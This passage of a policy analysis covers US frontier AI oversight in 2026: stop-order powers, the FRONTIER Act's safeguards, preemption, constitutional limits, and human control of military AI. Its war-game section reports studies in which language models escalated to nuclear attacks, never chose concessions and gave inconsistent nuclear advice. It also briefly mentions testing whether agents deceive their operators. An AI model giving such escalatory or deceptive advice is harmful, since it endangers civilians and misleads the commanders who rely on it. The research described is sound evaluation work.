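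Chinese developers trail American ones by less in model quality than in computing, partly because they have used American technology. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that China was renting foreign computing equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. Since 19 November, however, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the answers of American models. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap in model quality could grow to nine months if such training stopped completely.

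Export decisions can change America's lead over China in AI by more than most safety rules would, and by far more than any American bill on testing or audits. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China regulates its developers too. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Official guidance from 2024 tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to ensure that their models refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions they should not answer. Regulators had registered more than 300 services by early 2025. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated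 content.

These rules show that an industry can make rapid progress under a system of official approval. But the Chinese tests largely cover political and other forbidden content, so an approval system for catastrophic risk could be more burdensome. The measures also exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

### How much delay would matter

A 30-day review of every release would make each American model reach the public a month late, but the delays would not add up, because developers could keep working on the next model during the review. America's lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, and its lead in unreleased models might not shrink at all. Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would also have to wait for each release.

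A limit on development is different because its effect accumulates. Suppose a cap on research computing slowed American progress by a third while China continued at full speed. In a year, American developers would make only eight months of progress at the old pace, so the lead would shrink by four months. A lead of six months would last

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 years.

A three-month lead would disappear in nine months, and a nine-month lead in 27 months. The leads would probably last longer than this, since Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

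How much a lost lead would matter depends on what AI can soon do. Armies and businesses take years to adopt new technology, so being three months behind may matter little to them. If AI starts to do most AI research, a three-month lead could grow quickly. But that research would need huge amounts of computing, which is where China is weakest. The people most worried about self-improving AI also think a reckless American company could cause the same disaster as a Chinese one, and they would willingly give up some of the lead to do safety research.

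Disclosure rules, audits and a quick review before release would leave most of a three- to six-month lead intact. A cap that slowed progress by a third would probably need China's agreement if it lasted more than a year or two.

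## Who should hold the power to stop a model

A short federal review would reduce America's lead over China only slightly, but someone has to decide when a model fails it. Different proposals give that decision to the president, a cabinet secretary, an independent commission, a judge or a state. Whoever decides must be able to act quickly on technical evidence, and should have no easy way to use the power for anything else.

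### The candidates

The White House in effect held the power to stop a model in June 2026. A president sees secret intelligence, can act within hours and answers to voters. But the White House didn't have to publish its reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out when the criteria are secret.

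Most of the federal bills give the power to a cabinet secretary, usually the secretary of commerce, whose department includes CAISI. The AI Kill Switch Act gives it to the secretary of homeland security, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill assigned testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so it may hesitate to stop a leading export. The president can dismiss any of these secretaries at will and can therefore usually get an order from them, though a secretary may at least have to sign a written finding.

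Under a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, the standards agency NIST would write the technical rules, and government and outside testers would examine models continuously (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A committee aide suggested that national security experts test for weapons design, while outsiders could test whether agents deceive their operators. This division makes sense because only the weapons testing needs classified knowledge. The framework does not settle who could enforce the rules.

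Congress could instead create a commission whose members come from both parties, serve fixed terms and lose their jobs only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this kind of protection from firing in 1935 but has narrowed that ruling since. In May 2025 it let Trump keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of their posts while they sued. Anyone drafting a bill now should assume the president may be able to fire the commissioners. A commission would still have some value, since several people would have to vote and the minority could publish a dissent.

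Federal judges have life tenure and buy nothing from AI companies, but they can't start an investigation. Under the draft that Anthropic circulated, an administration could therefore protect a favoured company by never going to court. Senator Ted Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges", which could mean courts or outside evaluators.

A state government doesn't buy weapons from AI companies, and its attorney general answers to different voters from the president. California's recommendations of November 2026 call for baseline standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both the California and federal proposals for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. A state would find that especially hard without access to classified intelligence. Its order could also affect users in other states. For example,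 an order from California could cut off a hospital in Ohio from a model it uses.

### A regulator that is also a customer

The armed forces and intelligence agencies want the best models on good terms, but a safety regulator should not care about the terms. If the same officials buy models and regulate their safety, they can trade a safety decision for a concession in a contract.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force mixes the two roles. Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated for the Pentagon in the dispute with Anthropic, and according to Stan he will also build the companies' incident-reporting system. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to report its most serious incidents through a system he designed. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen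 Horowitz.

Suppose a supplier refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance and is about to release a new one. An official with the power to block the release could press the company to give in without mentioning the contract. The official could always cite a genuine risk, because the leading models can all do something alarming, such as breaking into a simulated network. The company would still know that it was expected to allow the surveillance. A stop order could apply the same pressure as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, but less openly.

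It is unclear whether the government has restricted a model to punish its developer. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models about three months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. But officials also delayed a model from OpenAI, which had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos itself. The restrictions therefore seem to reflect alarm about hacking more than retaliation.

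A military customer can also make a regulator too lenient. If the armed forces came to depend on a model during a war, few secretaries would suspend it, however badly it behaved. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill also lets the secretary apply an order to some users and not others, which could keep a dangerous model available to the people defending hospitals and power grids, or let the Pentagon keep a model that everyone else could no longer use.

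### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict for two decades. From 1954 it made nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and judged whether the stations were safe. In the early 1970s, tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core, and some researchers who worked for the commission voiced them at public hearings. Critics argued that an agency responsible for the industry's growth would not want to hear bad news about it. In 1974 Congress split the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and promotion and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

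The comparison supports separating the two jobs, but it is imperfect. The old commission's enthusiasm made it lenient towards a whole industry, whereas a customer may favour one supplier and punish another. The commission had also developed much of the technology and employed people who understood it. The government doesn't build frontier models, so a new regulator would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates. The NRC also had years to assess a power station, while a frontier model may be out of date in months.

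The split also did not give the NRC authority over nuclear weapons or the navy's reactors. A similar split for AI would stop the Pentagon from regulating its suppliers, but it would not give anyone new oversight of how the Pentagon used their models.

The split may also have reduced the number of reactors built. The NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand, high costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain much of that, but a safety regulator also has a reason to be cautious, because people blame it for accidents and rarely for power stations that nobody built. The NRC has also become less independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

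Congress could get part of the benefit without a new agency. It could bar officials who negotiate AI contracts from taking part in decisions to stop a model and require the regulator to publish a log of its contacts with the Pentagon about each supplier.

### Safeguards against abuse

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed safeguards:

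1. **Provisional order.** The secretary of commerce makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary must show the developer the evidence and demonstrate that it is adequate.
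3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.
4. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order normally stays in force meanwhile, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Every order must also state what would end it. The secretary must lift it once the risk has passed.

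The second half of this procedure has a serious gap, because no court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. A secretary could suspend a model the week before its launch, let the order lapse after 45 days and never issue a final order, and no judge would examine the evidence. The public might not hear of it either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders. The developer in the earlier example, which would lose about $660 million from a 30-day wait, would lose about $990 million from a 45-day one.

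The developer could still go to court immediately to argue that the act, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. But that right may not extend to a complaint that a specific order punished the company for its opinions. Congress could fix this by letting the court review a provisional order within a week.

The bill bars the use of other federal powers only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could still use them by giving a different reason, such as that the supplier is untrustworthy. The bill's procedure is still better than the export control process Anthropic faced in June, because federal law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

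| Safeguard | Where it appears | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | FRONTIER Act: final orders are public | The secretary need not publish test methods in advance |
| Evidence standard | FRONTIER Act: adequate evidence. Anthropic's draft: the court decides without deference | "Adequate" is vague |
| Deadlines | FRONTIER Act: 45 days, then 90 | No limit on renewals |
| Judicial review | FRONTIER Act: after a final order. Senate talks: a challenge in court. Anthropic's draft: before any order | Too late in the first, perhaps too slow in the last |
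| Removal protection | None in the FRONTIER, SAFE AI or Kill Switch bills, which rely on cabinet secretaries | Courts might strike it down |
| Reports to Congress | FRONTIER Act: within three days of an order, and twice a year | Congress can't lift an order by itself |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process in their outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

A deadline can favour either side, depending on what happens when it passes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order lapses unless the secretary makes a full case. The federal plan that OpenAI proposed in June would require an evaluation by CAISI before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI didn't finish in time. If CAISI were understaffed, it would therefore approve models by default.

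The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override an order. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would therefore usually need two-thirds of both houses. Congress would have more control if long-lasting orders expired unless it voted to extend them.

### One national rule or a floor

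The dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is partly about whether states, as well as the federal government, may stop a model. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. In a passage DLA Piper quotes, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", since companies build a model in one state and people use it in all 50.

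Trump tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he objected to a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which expected states to challenge any concrete steps. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In the same order, he told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform policy that would override state laws, as another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), explains.

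Supporters of state laws want federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding federal standards but wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". State laws on frontier models already exist and federal ones don't, so the public could lose existing protections if a weaker federal law replaced them. State officials could also act against a company that a president shielded.

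The three-year override of state laws in the Great American AI Act draft was an attempt at compromise. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the override would have spared general laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and have state attorneys general enforce the federal rules instead. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

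Three years is a long time in this field. If hacking ability kept doubling every eight months, the slower of the two British estimates, it would grow during the override by a factor of

2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23.

In July the sponsors narrowed the override but also dropped the time limit. The July text was ambiguous about existing state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace them. The July text does not clearly forbid a state from ordering a dangerous model off the market.

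By late 2026 the revised FRONTIER Act and the other main bills had moved away from preempting state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a bill that would override state laws had stalled by the end of September. Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, praised the act for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But the White House still wants a single national rule, and Trump could insist on one before signing any bill.

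The argument for a single national rule is strongest for stop orders and weakest for reports. A company can file two reports about the same accident with little extra work, but if California orders a shutdown while the Pentagon is relying on the model, the state's order and the Pentagon's need can't both be met. Congress could give federal stop orders priority over conflicting state orders and keep state laws on disclosure and audits in place.

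### Whether a stop order would be constitutional

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, and courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption software online despite export controls, and a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. A developer could argue that a model's parameters are similar to source code because researchers study and build on them.

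The strongest reply is that a model's parameters are mainly functional, since nobody reads hundreds of billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Even when code counts as speech, courts allow more regulation of its function than of its expressive content. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule about whether a model can break into computers has a good chance of surviving on the same reasoning.

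A test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen is harder to defend this way, since it examines what the model says. But courts have occasionally restrained ordinary speech when the danger was great enough. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A stop order against an open-weight model would be just as useless once people had copied it.

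If courts treated publishing a model as speech, the procedure for stopping it would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it didn't guarantee a quick decision by a judge, and said that the censor must bear the burden of going to court. Anthropic's draft would meet that standard, but the FRONTIER Act might not, because it allows 45 days without a judge. The government could answer that the Court doesn't require the same procedure for permits unrelated to content. The free speech objection is weakest for a model that a company only uses internally, because the company isn't publishing anything.

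A demand about a model's opinions would be much harder to defend. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make such demands a condition of release. The draft Great American AI Act would have directed the secretary of commerce to study how the government pressures AI companies over content. Since the secretary would issue stop orders under the FRONTIER Act, someone else should probably do the study.

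An administration that relies on old laws may lack the clear authority from Congress that the Supreme Court required in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. Export law has no specific provision for withdrawing an AI model from the American public, so a company might well win a case like June's if it could get a court to hear it. An explicit statute would largely solve this problem.

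A president might also claim that Congress can't restrict emergency action in wartime, which would threaten the FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure. The best reply to that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

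## Whether human control works in military use

Supporters of military discretion trust commanders to use their judgment, as Directive 3000.09 requires, while supporters of a treaty on military AI want to make meaningful human control a legal duty. Either approach could fail if the person in charge routinely approves whatever the machine recommends. Researchers have mostly studied what language models recommend in a crisis separately from how readily people follow a machine's advice. There is much less evidence from real wars, and some of it comes from anonymous sources.

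### Simulated crises in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They ran ten games with each model in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150.

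Every model escalated early on, and none de-escalated significantly later, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which for GPT-3.5 came to slightly more than one per game. The version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks 7 per cent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." The ordinary GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario.

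*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models played a game about a fictional confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

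Some of the differences were worrying. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. After a restrained first move, the probability of an aggressive second move was 65 per cent for the experts and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Such a model would therefore be a poor tool for rehearsing how a particular adversary might behave.

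### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side declared an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

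| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single game. That was the only time a model chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the software occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one.

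No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on time pressure. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, so an official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was restrained.

The most alarming figure Payne reports is tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but this counts every move at or above that level, including threats of a strategic strike in which nothing is fired. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side with enough territory won. Escalating could therefore help a model win, so its moves may not show what it would advise a real president.

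Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models for advice instead of making them compete. The questions were based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

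Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It often reached the level of nuclear use in Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The results evidently depend at least as much on the design of the test as on the model.

The advice was also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer on all five attempts for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might produce a very different answer. The models also recommended nuclear options three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, though this may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether 23 per cent is unusually high.

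None of these studies tested a model advising a real commander. A leader in a crisis hears from several advisers, can call the other side, and knows that real people will die. Even the experts who played Lamparth's scenario knew it was a game. The models are also out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. The simulations are good evidence that models sometimes give dangerous advice and that a deadline may prompt it, but they don't show how often an officer would follow that advice.

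### Whether people overrule a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

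Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts about half of all first answers, so people gave way in up to

0.23 ÷ 0.5 = 46 per cent

of disagreements. The true figure is lower if some of them abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. When the survey described the adviser as extensively trained and tested, more people changed their answers for a human analyst than for an AI, so part of the apparent trust in AI may be trust in advice generally.

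Soldiers might behave differently from the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time and the civilians 23 per cent. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. The cadets were less prone to this mistake and took more account of how well tested the adviser was.

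Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, which is little better than chance. Someone who is good at a task has less reason to listen to an adviser, and the first survey found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less. The cadets might do worse on a task they found hard. Training still seems worthwhile, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for it.

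Real targeting systems could encourage more deference than these experiments did. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, but an officer reviewing a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes when the machine was consistently accurate, so an officer who has seen a system get 99 targets right will probably check the next one less carefully.

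### Lavender and the arithmetic of review

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Their sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred names that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

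The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders chose to require. Nobody outside the army has been able to check the 20-second or 10 per cent figure.

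If both figures were right, one officer could review

3,600 ÷ 20 = 180

targets an hour, of which 18 would be wrong. An officer who caught none of the errors would approve all 18, and one who caught half would approve nine. The table extends the calculation to slower reviews, with the same error rate.

| Time per target | Targets an hour | Wrong targets approved, none caught | Wrong targets approved, half caught |
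| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Slowing down helps even if the officer never catches an error, because fewer targets get approved. An army that hired more officers to keep up the pace would lose that benefit, and any remaining benefit from review would depend on how many errors each officer caught.

It would be difficult to catch half of the errors with the check the sources described, which was to confirm that the target is a man. That might reveal that a woman is using a suspect's phone, but it can't reveal that a man has no connection to Hamas. The reviewer needs evidence the machine didn't use, or at least enough time to examine the evidence it did use.

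The dispute over the 20-second reviews also matters less than it seems. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision was a commander's choice of how much certainty to accept. An officer at a screen could do little about that choice, however long each review took.

### Iran, Somalia and Ukraine

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus that cites Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

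That pace doesn't by itself prove that the reviews were careless. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take

1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours,

or the work of about 42 officers on eight-hour shifts. The American military could easily find 42 officers, and its planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. But part of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that an American army corps with Maven and 20 staff matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Some of the people whom Maven replaces would have noticed mistakes.

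The most serious known case is a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not reporting an investigation's findings. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by then, so AI's part in the strike remains uncertain.

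If Bloomberg and Petraeus are both right, the strike had the human approval that many proposals for human control would require. The person who approved it might have had out-of-date information, too little time or too much faith in the software. Each problem would need a different remedy, which is a good reason to publish the inquiry. The commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus also points out that when a strike gravely harms civilians, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

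An older case comes from Somalia, where the United States used an early version of Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced into American targeting there. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that AI made targeting more accurate. The rise is weak evidence that the software caused the harm, because Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and their number grew, which would probably have killed more civilians anyway. But the findings are a fair answer to the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer.

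In Ukraine, people still appear to choose most targets. Kahn and colleagues describe Ukrainian software, including a system called Delta, that gathers battlefield data and recommends actions. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to a target hit it 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. That is a large military advantage, but these hit rates do not measure how well operators choose their targets. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that one Ukrainian who develops drones saw the bombing of the school in Minab as an example of a risk already well known from partly autonomous weapons.

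### Human error without AI

Supporters of military AI can rightly reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Deferring to the system would have saved the passengers. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, as Horowitz and Kahn recount. The operators' standard practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

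The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes that the American-led coalition against Islamic State carried out in northern Iraq before Maven. They reported in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The experiments with aircraft offer another rough comparison, since even the cadets got 23 per cent of their practice rounds wrong when they had no advice and no time limit.

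None of these figures is directly comparable with Lavender's reported 10 per cent, because a strike can hit the right target and still kill a civilian next door, and the cadets were beginners at an artificial task. A fair comparison would give the same targets to a team with the software and a team without it, then check both teams' decisions against what investigators later found, but no army seems to have published one.

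A lower error rate also wouldn't guarantee fewer mistaken strikes. Suppose analysts without AI choose 100 targets a day and get 10 per cent wrong, while analysts with AI choose 1,000 and get 5 per cent wrong. The number of mistaken strikes would rise from 10 a day to

0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

The Iran war was still going on almost nine months after it began, so it doesn't support the hope that the extra strikes might save lives by ending the war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

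Armies could test how well their own reviewers catch mistakes. Airports test X-ray screeners by occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag. An army could similarly add known mistakes to the list of recommended targets, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them, and record how many each officer catches. It could also have officers assess the evidence before they see the machine's recommendation. A commander who learned that reviewers were catching only one planted error in ten would have a clear reason to slow down.
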